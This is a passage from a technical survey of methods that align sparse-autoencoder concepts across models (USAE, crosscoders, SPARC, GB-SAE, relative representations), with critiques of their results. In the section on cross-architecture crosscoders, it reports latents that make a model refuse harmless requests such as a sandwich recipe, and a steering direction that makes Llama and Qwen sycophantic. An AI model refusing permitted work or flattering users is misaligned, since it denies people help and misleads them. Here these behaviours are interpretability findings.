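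This application doesn't require joint training, however. The program optimises each model's image independently, and only the latent's number connects the images. A researcher could instead train separately, match a pair of latents afterwards, run ordinary activation maximisation on each, and compare the images in the same way. Thasarathan and colleagues reasonably claim only that such tasks become "more cumbersome" without a common code.

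They also report that results became sensitive to training settings as they added models, so they had to search for settings that worked. This weakens the claim that joint training scales better than matching afterwards. They analysed only the final layers, and a small share of the latents had no clear interpretation.

### Sparse crosscoders

For language models, researchers at Anthropic developed a similar method at about the same time. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, which computes one code from all the sources together. For model activations a₁, a₂ and so on, the code is

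f = ReLU(Σₘ Wₘaₘ + b)

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each model then has its own dictionary for rebuilding its activations from f.

A USAE computes a separate code from each model, so researchers can check whether the codes agree and can translate from one model to another. A crosscoder computes one code for all the models, so researchers have to look for sharing in the dictionaries instead. If a latent's dictionary vector is long in both models, both reconstructions use the latent. If the vector is long in one model and close to zero in the other, the latent appears to be exclusive to the first. Unlike in the USAE pseudocode, every dictionary learns from the common code, so training can shrink a latent's vector for a model whose reconstruction doesn't need it.

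Crosscoders were originally meant for comparing layers within one model, and Lindsey and colleagues compared joint with separate training in that setting. They trained one crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model, and a separate autoencoder on each layer. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss because it could use a single latent for a feature that persists through many layers. But at large budgets, it needed about twice as much computation as the separate autoencoders to reach the same loss. If this also holds for different models, joint training gives a shorter list of latents without duplicates but requires more computation.

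Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that clustering the latents of separate autoencoders could in theory achieve the same consolidation, but they expect this to be difficult in practice, partly because of the randomness in training. For similar reasons, *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow one model through its training.

The team then compared the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with the same layer of the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. Fine-tuning is further training that turns a general text predictor into something more specific, such as an assistant. Of a million latents, between 4,000 and 5,000 appeared exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest were shared, with clear gaps between the three groups. The two dictionary vectors of a shared latent usually pointed in almost the same direction, but for a few thousand latents they were unrelated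 or opposed. Most of the exclusive latents were hard to interpret.

A second experiment used ten layers from each of three models of different sizes. The team measured the length of each latent's dictionary vector for all 30 layers and looked for common patterns. Early layers shared latents across all three sizes, and so did late layers, but the middle layers of the smallest model formed a separate pattern from those of the two larger models. This suggests that larger models develop new representations in their middle layers. The team describes the whole note as preliminary.

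### When shared latents look exclusive

The three clear groups were partly an artefact of how the original crosscoder keeps its code sparse. It adds an L1 penalty to the loss, equal to each latent's value times the summed lengths of its dictionary vectors. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways this penalty can make a shared latent look exclusive to one model.

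They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and the latent's value is fixed at 1. For each model, training chooses the length d of the dictionary vector that minimises

(c − d)² + λd

where c is the concept's true strength and λ is the size of the penalty. The best length is c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.3, the chat model's vector has a length of 0.85, while the base model's has a length of 0. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has a weaker version of the same concept.

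The second problem, latent decoupling, arises because the penalty can be the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive ones. If a concept's dictionary vectors have a length of 1 in both models, a shared latent with a value of 5 adds 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 to the penalty. Two exclusive latents, one per model and each with a value of 5, add 5 + 5 = 10. Training can therefore produce two latents for the same concept, one that appears as "chat only" and one as "base only".

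To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. For a latent that looks exclusive to the chat model, they ask what multiple β of its contribution best fits the activations of each model:

β = argmin over β of Σ ‖βf(x)d − h(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the latent's value for input x, d is its chat dictionary vector, and h(x) is the activation of the base or the chat model. The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's β is near 0 for a truly chat-specific latent and near 1 for one equally present in both models. The paper also computes this ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part it misses. After complete shrinkage, the concept appears in the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder misses, whereas after decoupling, other latents have already reconstructed it.

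The team applied this test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. In the crosscoder with the L1 penalty, 3,176 latents appeared exclusive to the chat model, but most of them failed the test.

### BatchTopK as a remedy

Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the highest values over a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more active latents than others. Dictionary vectors no longer shrink just because they are penalised. BatchTopK also encourages sharing, because a shared latent takes up only one of the limited places in the code, instead of the two needed for a pair of exclusive latents. Most of the latents that this crosscoder labelled as exclusive to the chat model passed the test.

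They then tested whether the supposedly exclusive latents account for the difference in the two models' behaviour. They took the base model's activations, added the chat-model contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. The closer the resulting predictions were to the chat model's own, the more of the difference those latents captured.

With either sparsity rule, using all the crosscoder's latents closed 78% of the gap for the first nine tokens of a response. But the lengths of the dictionary vectors identified the important latents only with BatchTopK. The team took the 3,176 latents in each crosscoder that looked most specific to the chat model and split them in half by this measure. With BatchTopK, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap and the other half only 6%. With the L1 penalty, the more chat-specific half did no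 better than the other. Latent scaling did identify the important latents in the L1 crosscoder, which suggests that they were present but mislabelled.

Even the improved crosscoder misses a good deal. Over full responses, all its latents together closed 59% of the gap, but the part of the chat model's activations that it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. It also cannot distinguish a concept that is new in the chat model from an old one that now activates on different inputs. Minder and colleagues suggest that latent scaling might work on other kinds of dictionaries. If so, researchers could search for model-specific concepts with a separately trained autoencoder instead of a crosscoder.

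BatchTopK has since become a common choice. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, uses it to avoid these artefacts. The paper also divides the length of each dictionary vector by the square root of the model's width, because comparing raw lengths could favour the wider model.

### Crosscoders across different architectures

A base model and its fine-tuned version are an easy case for a crosscoder, because most of their features are the same and point in similar directions. For models trained independently, latents can look shared when they are not.

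In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small language models from scratch on the same billion tokens, one dense and one a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. A standard crosscoder labelled many latents as shared even though each latent's two dictionary vectors, one per model, were nearly at right angles. The team concluded that the crosscoder overestimates how much the models have in common.

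That conclusion doesn't follow from the angles. There is no reason to expect two models trained from different random weights to represent the same concept in the same direction, even if their activations have the same length. Unrelated directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the two models' directions for a shared concept would be too. The angle is informative for a model and its fine-tuned version only because fine-tuning starts from the base model's directions.

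The team's remedy, a set of latents with identical dictionary vectors in both models, has the same problem. It improved their results, but it forces independently trained models to use the same directions. They ultimately counted 18,940 shared latents, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model, and 910 exclusive to the mixture of experts, with no clear gaps between the groups. It would be unwise to read much into the difference between the last two counts until someone checks those latents individually.

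*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses the bias towards sharing with a method that doesn't compare angles. Every latent in a standard crosscoder can help reconstruct both models' activations, so training tends to make it useful for both. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, even the 500 latents weighted most heavily towards Llama had, on average, 11% of their total vector length in Qwen's dictionary.

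The dedicated feature crosscoder divides the latents into three sets in advance: one for each model and one shared. A latent reserved for Llama is computed only from Llama's activations and has no vector in Qwen's dictionary. In the main experiments, 5% of the latents are exclusive. Researchers choose the number of exclusive latents, so it can't be used to estimate how much the models differ.

In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, the new design recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it also produced more false positives. The test of exclusivity on real models used steering, which means adding a latent's dictionary vector to a model's activations while it generates text. A separately trained linear map translated the vector into the other model's space, and Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects of steering were in the two models.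 More of the new design's exclusive latents had effects that failed to transfer. The map could have caused some of these failures, because a map trained to minimise average error may handle rare directions badly.

The most convincing results concern individual latents. One latent in Qwen affected how closely the model's answers followed the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but strengthening the latent made it produce propaganda, and suppressing the latent made it answer more truthfully. Steering Llama with a translated version of the latent had almost no effect. A second comparison revealed a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright, a difference the researchers had not known to look for. Strengthening this latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

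Such cases were a minority. The paper reports that most exclusive latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and it recommends the method for initial screening, followed by other tests.

Jiralerspong and Bricken also tested whether the correspondence between the dictionaries could be used to transfer a behaviour from one model to the other. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without the crosscoder, and located the shared latents whose Llama vectors were closest to it. A weighted average of the same latents' Qwen vectors made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way, so the transfer worked, at least in this example.

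However, joint training did not make the results fully reproducible. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five runs, which used different seeds or different numbers of exclusive latents. A latent for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in four runs, and narrower ones for topics such as Taiwan and Hong Kong appeared in only two or three. As with separate autoencoders, a concept's absence from one joint dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

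## Forcing all models to use the same latent dimensions

In SPARC, Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues make every model use the same active latents for a given item, whereas each encoder in a USAE selects its own. They also extend joint training from images to captions. Their main experiment has three streams, or sources of activations: DINOv2, CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder. Each stream supplies one vector for the whole photograph or caption, so SPARC doesn't need patches or interpolation between grids.

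### How the joint choice works

Each stream s has its own encoder, which turns an activation xₛ into one score, or logit, per latent:

hₛ = Wₛ(xₛ − bₛ) + cₛ

where Wₛ is a weight matrix and bₛ and cₛ are offsets. SPARC adds up the logits of all the streams and applies TopK once, to the total:

I = TopK(Σₛ hₛ)

I is a list of K positions shared by all streams. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues call this shared selection Global TopK, and the usual rule, where each stream selects its own positions, Local TopK. Each stream's code zₛ keeps that stream's own logits at the positions in I, with negative values replaced by zero, and is zero everywhere else.

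Here is an example with two streams, three latents and K = 1.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of stream A | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Logits of stream B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Sum | 3.1 | 3.0 | 4.9 |

If each stream's latent is chosen separately, A uses latent 1 and B uses latent 2, so their codes share no active latent. The joint choice is latent 3, which gives A the code (0, 0, 2.5) and B the code (0, 0, 2.4). In each stream, latent 3 is nearly as strong as the strongest latent.

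A shared position doesn't guarantee that the latent is active in every stream. If two streams have logits of 5 and −1 for a latent, TopK may select it because the sum is 4, but the second stream's value becomes zero. So the paper's claim that Global TopK forces the same latents to activate in all streams is slightly too strong.

During training, every decoder has to rebuild its own stream's activation from every stream's code. With E(x, x̂) = ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖², the squared error relative to the size of the activation (NMSE), the loss is

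L = Σₛ E(xₛ, x̂ₛ→ₛ) + λ Σₛ≠ₜ E(xₜ, x̂ₛ→ₜ)

where x̂ₛ→ₜ is the estimate of stream t's activation from stream s's code. The first sum is self-reconstruction and the second is cross-reconstruction. In the main experiments λ is 1. All the encoders and decoders learn at every step, so DINOv2's dictionary also trains on codes from CLIP. In the published USAE procedure, it would train only on its own.

With three streams, each batch takes 3 encodings and 9 decodings. Training took under 25 minutes on one H100 graphics card, using precomputed activations. With ten streams, it took about two hours.

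### Label agreement on Open Images

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC on Open Images, a collection of labelled photographs, with 8,192 latents and K = 64. To test whether a latent means the same thing in two streams, they took the 50 test items that activated it most in each stream and counted the labels on those items. If a and b are the two lists of counts, the agreement is

J = Σ min(a_c, b_c) / Σ max(a_c, b_c)

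where c runs over the labels. This is a generalised Jaccard similarity, which is 1 for identical counts and 0 if the lists have no label in common. If one stream's items carry the labels person 40 times, cat 9 times and car once, and the other's carry person 50 times, J is 40/60, or about 0.67.

The team repeated the test without the joint choice, without cross-reconstruction, and without either. The next subsection explains the "all labels merged" column below.

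| Choice of latents | Cross-reconstruction | Label agreement | Agreement with all labels merged | Live in all three streams | Live in only one or two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | yes | 0.80 | 0.81 | 84.4% | 0% |
| Joint | no | 0.73 | 0.81 | 98.2% | 0.2% |
| Separate | yes | 0.26 | 0.32 | 43.6% | 56.4% |
| Separate | no | 0.17 | 0.35 | 85.7% | 14.3% |

USAE, retrained on the same data, scored 0.22. The version in the last row has nothing tying the streams together, so its score of 0.17 is roughly the agreement to expect from arbitrary pairs of latents. That score doesn't measure how well post-hoc matching works, because the test compares latents with the same index without first matching them.

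The last row also shows that live latents need not be aligned, since 85.7% of latents were live in all three streams but their labels barely agreed. Partly dead latents were most common when the streams were trained with cross-reconstruction but selected their latents separately. In that version, 45% of the latents were dead for CLIP's text encoder but only 2.4% for DINOv2.

### How much of the agreement is built in

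With joint TopK, a latent can be active only on the items for which it was selected, and this pool of items is the same for every stream. With 112,699 test items, 64 latents selected per item and about 6,900 live latents, the average pool has about 1,000 items, or less than 1% of the test set. All three streams draw their top 50 from that pool. If it consists mostly of bird photographs, each stream's top 50 will be mostly birds, even if the streams' values within the pool are unrelated. If the pool has 50 items or fewer and all the values are positive, the three lists contain the same items.

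High agreement shows that the joint choice selects sensible groups of images, because unrelated images would produce more varied labels. Each stream might still activate the latent for different things on its own. The results without cross-reconstruction support this reading, since the joint choice alone raised agreement from 0.17 to 0.73 even though no decoder had to use another stream's code.

The measure also exaggerates the gap between joint and separate choices. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues computed it at several levels of the Open Images label hierarchy, in which tiger and leopard both fall under carnivore, then mammal, animal and finally entity. At the top level, every label becomes "entity", so J is the smaller number of labels divided by the larger. Separate choices with cross-reconstruction scored only 0.32 even there. Since all the labels are the same at that level, the low score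 must come from unequal numbers of labels, which arise when a latent is dead in one stream, activates on fewer than 50 items, or activates on images with fewer labels.

Merging labels can never lower J, so the top-level score is a ceiling for the others. The separate version could not have scored above 0.32 with these counts, however well its labels matched. Dividing each score by its ceiling gives 0.99 for the full method, 0.91 for the joint choice alone, 0.80 for cross-reconstruction alone and 0.48 for neither. SPARC still scores highest, but its lead is much smaller than the uncorrected scores of 0.80 and 0.26 suggest. This correction is rough, since streams that respond to different images will also tend to have different numbers of labels.

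Retrieval is a harder test by construction. The team used a code from one stream as a query and searched the other stream's codes for the most similar one. The score is the percentage of queries whose top result was the true partner. The team trained separate versions with smaller encoders on MS COCO, a smaller collection of captioned photographs.

| Choice of latents | Cross-reconstruction | Open Images: CLIP image to DINOv2 | Open Images: CLIP image to caption | COCO: CLIP image to DINOv2 | COCO: CLIP image to caption |
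|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | yes | 35.2% | 3.4% | 76.2% | 42.1% |
| Joint | no | 7.8% | 1.0% | 25.9% | 18.1% |
| Separate | yes | 36.6% | 1.1% | 69.4% | 36.5% |
| Separate | no | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These results nearly reverse the ranking of the middle two versions. The joint choice alone scored 0.73 on label agreement but retrieves poorly. Cross-reconstruction alone, which scored 0.26, retrieves about as well as the full method between the two image encoders, and slightly better on Open Images. The joint choice helps more between images and captions, but even there CLIP's original vectors found the right caption for 9.8% of Open Images photographs, almost three times as often as SPARC's codes. Some loss is unsurprising, because the codes are sparse and CLIP was trained to match images with captions directly.

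### Encoding one stream on its own

Since the joint choice uses every stream's logits, a stream's code depends on the other streams' inputs as well as its own. Suppose A in the earlier example is a photograph and B is its caption. If a new caption has logits (2.9, 0.3, 0.2), the sums become 5.9, 0.5 and 2.7, and the joint choice moves to latent 1. The photograph's code changes from (0, 0, 2.5) to (3.0, 0, 0), even though the photograph is the same.

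This matters most for the cross-reconstruction scores. SPARC's average R² for rebuilding one of the three streams from another's code is 0.51, compared with 0.29 for USAE. But when SPARC rebuilds a caption's vector from the photograph's code, the caption has already influenced which latents that code contains. There are about 10¹⁶¹ ways to choose 64 positions out of 8,192, so the choice can carry a lot of information about the caption. USAE computes the code from the source stream alone. SPARC's 0.51 therefore measures performance on an easier task, predicting one stream from another's values after both streams have influenced which latents are used.

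SPARC's equations define a code only for a complete set of streams. For a photograph without a caption, the obvious approach is to apply TopK to the available logits. The photograph in the example would then get latent 1 instead of latent 3. The encoders aren't trained for this case, because all the streams are always present during training.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues include retrieval tests in which a complete set is impossible. They searched Open Images with 12 short captions of their own, such as "Black cat" and "Books stacked on a wooden desk", which have no matching photograph in the collection. They also used seven photographs from outside the collection to search for captions. Some of these searches worked well. One outside photograph, encoded by either image encoder, brought up captions about laptops, and another brought up captions about snowy mountains. However, these are selected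 examples with no overall score. The queries are certain to be free of the other stream's influence, but the items being searched have partners, which may have helped to choose their latents.

For one outside photograph, CLIP's image code retrieved captions about dogs on sofas, while DINOv2's retrieved captions about hills, a sewing machine and electronic devices. Such different results would be odd if both codes had used the same 64 positions, so the team probably encoded the streams separately in this test.

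The scored retrieval results suggest the same thing. If each photograph and its partner had shared a joint choice at test time, the set of active positions alone should have been enough to find most partners among the 112,699 items. The joint choice without cross-reconstruction scored only 7.8%. This isn't conclusive, because SPARC sets negative values to zero, which could leave two codes with few active positions in common. But if the codes came from a joint choice, the scores for a single stream would presumably be even lower.

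The most direct evidence comes from *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), which trained SPARC on four language models. The average share of variance SPARC explained fell from 0.73 to 0.61 when latents were selected separately for each model.

### Whether some streams dominate the choice

Adding raw logits gives the most influence to the stream with the largest logits. If stream A's logits in the example were ten times larger, the sums would be 30.1, 4.8 and 27.4, and the joint choice would be latent 1. Stream B would have a value of just 0.1 for that latent, and its logits would have had no effect on the choice.

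Two parts of the training counteract this. The loss measures each error relative to the size of the activation, so a stream with large activations can't dominate it. Cross-reconstruction also pushes the logits towards similar sizes, because a code that is ten times too large for another stream's decoder produces a poor estimate. But the choice itself doesn't equalise the streams, a weakness that Ognev and colleagues also point out.

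Streams of the same kind can also outweigh the rest when the shared latents are chosen. With five image streams and five text streams, a latent that suits the text encoders can displace one needed to reconstruct DINOv2's features. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained SPARC on several combinations of encoders and found that DINOv2's reconstruction from its own code was worse in larger combinations. Its R² was 0.72 with two other image encoders, 0.68 with four, and 0.38 with all ten encoders.

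The loss may contribute just as much to the decline. It sums the cross-reconstruction errors instead of averaging them, so at λ = 1 three streams have 3 self-reconstruction terms and 6 cross-reconstruction terms, while ten streams have 10 and 90. As streams are added, how well a code reconstructs its own stream therefore counts for less of the loss. Lowering λ as the number of streams grows would show how much of the decline comes from this.

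### What the joint choice costs

Each stream's self-reconstruction gets worse because the stream can't always use the latents it would use on its own. In tests with different values of K and numbers of latents, choosing latents jointly raised self-reconstruction NMSE by 0.030 to 0.060 and lowered cross-reconstruction NMSE by 0.044 to 0.156. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues consider this worthwhile because the gains are generally two to three times the losses. The comparison uses cross-reconstruction from joint codes, so the gain would probably be smaller for a stream encoded alone.

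In the full method, 15.6% of the latents are dead, meaning they never activate. The joint choice isn't the only cause, since only 1.6% are dead when it is used without cross-reconstruction. Separate choices with cross-reconstruction leave even more dead on average, about 21% per stream, but the number varies between streams.

Individual latents also became worse at identifying known labels. For each of 432 labels, the team found the single latent that best predicted whether an image had the label and measured its prediction loss, where lower is better and random guessing scores 0.693. The full method had the highest average loss of the four versions in every stream. For CLIP's text encoder, its loss was 0.565, compared with 0.490 for the version with separate choices and no cross-reconstruction. A compromise that serves three streams may fit any one label less precisely. The team cautions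 that a useful latent need not correspond to a label in the dataset.

SPARC's list of live latents would also be of little help in finding concepts that one model has and another lacks, because in the full method every latent was live in all three streams or in none. The sum could select a latent that only DINOv2 uses if DINOv2's logit were large enough, but no such latent appeared in the test.

### Finding objects from text with a vision-only model

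DINOv2 was trained without text, so it can't normally relate an image to a word. A shared code makes this possible. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues encoded an object's name with CLIP's text encoder and an image with DINOv2, then took the dot product of the two codes. They used a standard attribution method to find which parts of the image contributed most to the dot product, and compared those parts with the object's true outline in COCO.

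The average overlap (mean intersection over union) was 0.143 with the joint choice and 0.129 with separate choices. Comparing CLIP's image and text vectors directly gave 0.157, and DETR, an object-detection model, gave 0.305. So DINOv2 came close to CLIP at a task it could not do before, though neither located objects very accurately.

Some of this overlap may not depend on the text. SPARC highlighted the bed in a picture of a bedroom when given "Wall", "Lamps" or "Pillows", while plain CLIP similarity highlighted the right area each time. For "Grass" and "Rocks", SPARC mostly highlighted the animals in the foreground. The paper presents these as failures on detailed or background queries. But COCO's labelled objects are often the most prominent things in the picture, and the test excluded small ones, so a method that always highlighted the main object would also score reasonably well. Running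 the same test with the wrong object names would show how much the text contributes.

The alternative is to skip the text encoder and use the latents already associated with an object. This gave an overlap of 0.137 for DINOv2. It works badly for common objects because the labelling rule assigned more than 500 latents to "person" and nearly 300 to "car", and some of these activated on images containing neither a person nor a car.

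### Whether the comparison with USAE was fair

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used the official USAE code, changed only how it loads data, and gave USAE the same activations, number of latents, K, learning rate and number of passes through the data as SPARC. The comparison favours SPARC in two ways, even though these settings match.

The published USAE procedure updates only one model's part per step. For the same number of passes, each part of a three-stream USAE therefore gets about a third as many updates as the corresponding part of SPARC, and with ten streams it gets a tenth. The learning rate of 0.0001 was also the best in the team's sweep for SPARC. Thasarathan and colleagues had warned that their method is sensitive to such settings, but the team doesn't report searching for better ones for the baseline, or standardising the activations as Thasarathan and colleagues had done.

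In a test with three vision models, the setting USAE was designed for, the USAE baseline's own codes gave an R² of 0.18 for DINOv2 and 0.26 for a vision transformer. Thasarathan and colleagues had reported 0.77 and 0.59. They trained their USAE on ImageNet patches, so the numbers need not match, but a drop this large suggests that the baseline was poorly trained more than that the method is flawed.

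With ten encoders, USAE's estimates hardly depended on the input. One of the ten was E5, a text encoder. USAE scored an R² of 0.794 when it rebuilt E5's caption vectors from E5's own code and 0.790 when it rebuilt them from DINOv2's code for the photograph. That code is unlikely to explain 79% of the variance in the caption vectors when it explains only 1% of the variance in DINOv2's own activations. The score probably rewards predicting the average vector. If R² compares the error with a single overall mean, instead of a separate mean for each number in the vector, a model that outputs the same vector for every caption can score highly as long as the caption vectors are similar.

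This would also affect how to read SPARC's scores. In the ten-encoder test, SPARC rebuilt E5's vectors with an R² between 0.32 and 0.72, depending on the source, always below the R² of USAE's nearly constant guess. Averaged over all 90 pairs of different encoders, the two methods score almost the same, 0.40 for SPARC and 0.38 for USAE. The average does not show that SPARC's estimates clearly depend on the input while USAE's barely do.

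The three-stream comparison is more favourable to SPARC. Judging by USAE's lowest scores in the ten-encoder test, a constant guess would score about 0.32 for CLIP's image encoder, 0.33 for its text encoder and 0 for DINOv2, an average of 0.22. USAE's 0.29 is only slightly above that average, while SPARC's 0.51 is well above it, though the joint choice helps SPARC.

SPARC also avoided most of the extreme failures that occurred when latents were selected separately for each stream, which included R² values as low as −222 for Swin, another image model. But in the test with three vision models, SPARC still rebuilt Swin's activations from Swin's own code with an R² of −1.57, far worse than predicting the mean, while the poorly trained USAE scored 0.15.

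The reported comparison therefore shows that SPARC outperformed one training run of USAE, but doesn't establish how the two methods compare when both are well tuned. When Ognev and colleagues trained both on language models, USAE reconstructed the activations slightly better than SPARC did. SPARC's published experiments all use a single random seed, so they can't show whether a second run would find the same shared latents.

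## Extending a shared set of concepts to new models

USAE and SPARC train an encoder and a dictionary for every model in a group, so neither can process activations from a model outside that group. A researcher who has labelled thousands of shared latents must still train new parts to study a newly released model. Later methods are designed to reduce that work and keep the existing labels valid. Some store the shared concepts in a form that a new model can use directly, while others map the new model's activations into an already labelled space.

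### A single dictionary for every model

*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) argues that USAE and SPARC align only the index of a concept. Latent 12 may stand for dog faces in both DINOv2 and SigLIP, but each model has its own vector for it, in its own space, and a third model can't use either. The paper's gated bottleneck sparse autoencoder (GB-SAE) stores one vector per shared concept. It processes a model's activations in four steps.

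1. A fixed random matrix, one per model, turns each activation into a vector a′ of 768 numbers. This roughly preserves the distances between a model's own activations, but it doesn't align different models.
2. One encoder, the same for all models, computes the code z = TopK(ReLU(Wa′ + b)), with 6,144 latents and K = 32.
3. Each latent has a learned gate value g between 0 and 1, which is the same for all models and inputs. The gate splits the latent's value into a shared part, gz, and a private part, (1 − g)z. A latent with a value of 10 and a gate of 0.9 contributes 9 to the shared part and 1 to the private part.
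4. The shared parts go through a common dictionary and the private parts through the model's own dictionary. The sum of the two results is the reconstruction of a′.

The loss has four terms. The first is the error of the full reconstruction. The second is the error of the reconstruction from the shared dictionary alone, which keeps the full reconstruction from relying entirely on the private dictionaries. The third penalises differences between pairs of models in their shared codes for the same patch, both in which latents are active and in how strongly they activate. The fourth is the average of g(1 − g), which is largest at g = 0.5, so minimising it pushes each gate towards 0 or 1.

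Zhu and Luo trained GB-SAE on ImageNet activations from ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2. The average R² was about 0.60 with both dictionaries and 0.54 with the shared one alone. To test whether the shared latents matter for classification, they used a linear classifier trained on each model's projected activations. With only the ten most important shared latents, the classifier made the same prediction as with the full reconstruction for 62% to 88% of images. When those ten were removed instead, the predictions matched for 26% to 48% of images.

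### How much the shared dictionary can share

An R² of 0.54 is too high for the shared dictionary to be using the same concepts in the same way for every model. For example, say a photograph of a dog has a projected activation of (1, 0) in model A and (0, 1) in model B. If both models have the same shared code, the common dictionary produces the same estimate for both. The best single estimate is (0.5, 0.5), which has a squared error of 0.5 for each model, compared with 1 for predicting zero. To rebuild both activations exactly, the dictionary needs separate dog vectors for A and B, which is how USAE and SPARC already represent the concept.

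If the projected activations of N models are perpendicular, identical shared codes can explain at most 1/N of the variance on average. Random projections to 768 numbers make activations from different models nearly perpendicular. Zhu and Luo also found that using one model's projected activations for an image to find the same image in another model did no better than guessing. The limit for three models is therefore about 0.33, well below the shared dictionary's score of 0.54. In a second test with four models, the shared dictionary still scored 0.54 to 0.55, although the limit is 0.25.

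The models' shared codes for the same image must therefore differ considerably, and many vectors in the shared dictionary probably serve mainly one model. The gate doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't depend on whether a latent activates in more than one model. Only the third loss term discourages it, and that term conflicts with the second. When Zhu and Luo gave more weight to reconstruction from the shared dictionary, reconstruction improved but finding the same image across models became much harder.

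The four-model test showed some sharing between models. It used the shared reconstruction of an image from one model to search for the same image among the reconstructions from another. The top result was correct for 3% of images, compared with 0.02% for random guessing among about 5,000 images.

### The retest of USAE and SPARC

Zhu and Luo also trained USAE, SPARC and separate autoencoders on the same three models.

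| Method | R², reconstruction from a model's own code | R², closest cross-model measure |
|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders | 0.71 | none |
| USAE | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| SPARC | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| GB-SAE | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The last column measures cross-reconstruction for USAE and SPARC, but GB-SAE's 0.54 measures how well a model's code rebuilds that same model's activations through the shared dictionary, which is easier. Zhu and Luo call the two measures approximate counterparts but still conclude that GB-SAE is substantially better.

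A direct comparison would be to decode DINOv2's shared code and measure how close the result is to SigLIP's activations. The same geometric argument limits that score, because the R² values of a single estimate for three perpendicular targets can't sum to more than 1. If the estimate scores 0.54 for its own model, it can average at most 0.23 for the other two. GB-SAE might therefore slightly outperform USAE at translation, but it could not match SPARC's 0.41.

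The retest is more informative about USAE. USAE scored 0.61, close to the average of about 0.66 that Thasarathan and colleagues reported for similar models, so this baseline seems better trained than the one in the SPARC paper.

GB-SAE also had the highest accuracy when Zhu and Luo trained ImageNet classifiers on the reconstructed features, at 86% compared with 78% for SPARC and 72% for USAE. However, GB-SAE's features appear to be averaged over all three models, as they are in the paper's trained retrieval test. A classifier trained only on the projected activations of ViT, the best single model, reached 85%, so GB-SAE adds little.

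### Adding CLIP to the finished dictionary

To test whether a new model can use the shared dictionary, Zhu and Luo froze the encoder, the gate and the shared dictionary and added CLIP's image encoder. They replaced the random projection with a trainable linear adapter and gave CLIP a new private dictionary. Training settled within four or five passes through the data. The full reconstruction had an R² of 0.83, but the shared dictionary alone reached only 0.48 to 0.50, depending on its weight in the loss.

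For CLIP, the private dictionary raises R² by about a third of the total variance, compared with 6% for the original models. This dictionary is as large as a separate autoencoder's, so the parts added for CLIP are more than half the size of such an autoencoder.

The score of 0.83 is surprisingly high, since even separate autoencoders averaged only 0.71 on the original models. If the score refers to the adapter's output instead of CLIP's original activations, the adapter could have raised it by learning to produce vectors that are easy to rebuild. The test also needs a control with a frozen dictionary of random vectors, because a trainable adapter might fit CLIP to almost any dictionary reasonably well.

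Zhu and Luo acknowledge three other limits. They tested only image models. The number of pairs in the alignment term grows with the square of the number of models, from 3 pairs for three models to 45 for ten. The split between shared and private concepts is sensitive to the weight on the gate term, and they could choose that weight only by trial and error.

### Describing inputs by their similarity to examples

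A different approach is to describe each input by how similar it is to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, replace an activation e with the list

r = (cos(e, e₁), cos(e, e₂), …, cos(e, eₘ))

where e₁ to eₘ are the same model's activations for the m anchors. A new model needs no training to produce such a list. It only has to process the same anchors, and its list has the same length as every other model's.

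Suppose one model represents an input as (3, 4) and two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1). The relative representation is (0.6, 0.8). If a second model rotates these vectors by 90 degrees and doubles their lengths, the input becomes (−8, 6) and the anchors become (0, 2) and (−2, 0), but the relative representation is still (0.6, 0.8). If the second model instead doubles only the first coordinate, the relative representation changes to (0.83, 0.55). The method therefore works only to the extent that different models preserve the angles between activations.

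Word vectors come fairly close to this. Moschella and colleagues compared two sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, on about 20,000 words. Using 300 random anchors raised the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same word from about 0 to 0.86.

They also connected one model's encoder to a classifier trained on another model's relative representations, without further training. With reviews and their translations as anchors, a classifier for English product reviews scored an F1 of 90 with its own encoder, 83 with a Spanish encoder and 66 with a Japanese one. Without relative representations, the Spanish and Japanese scores were 44 and 49.

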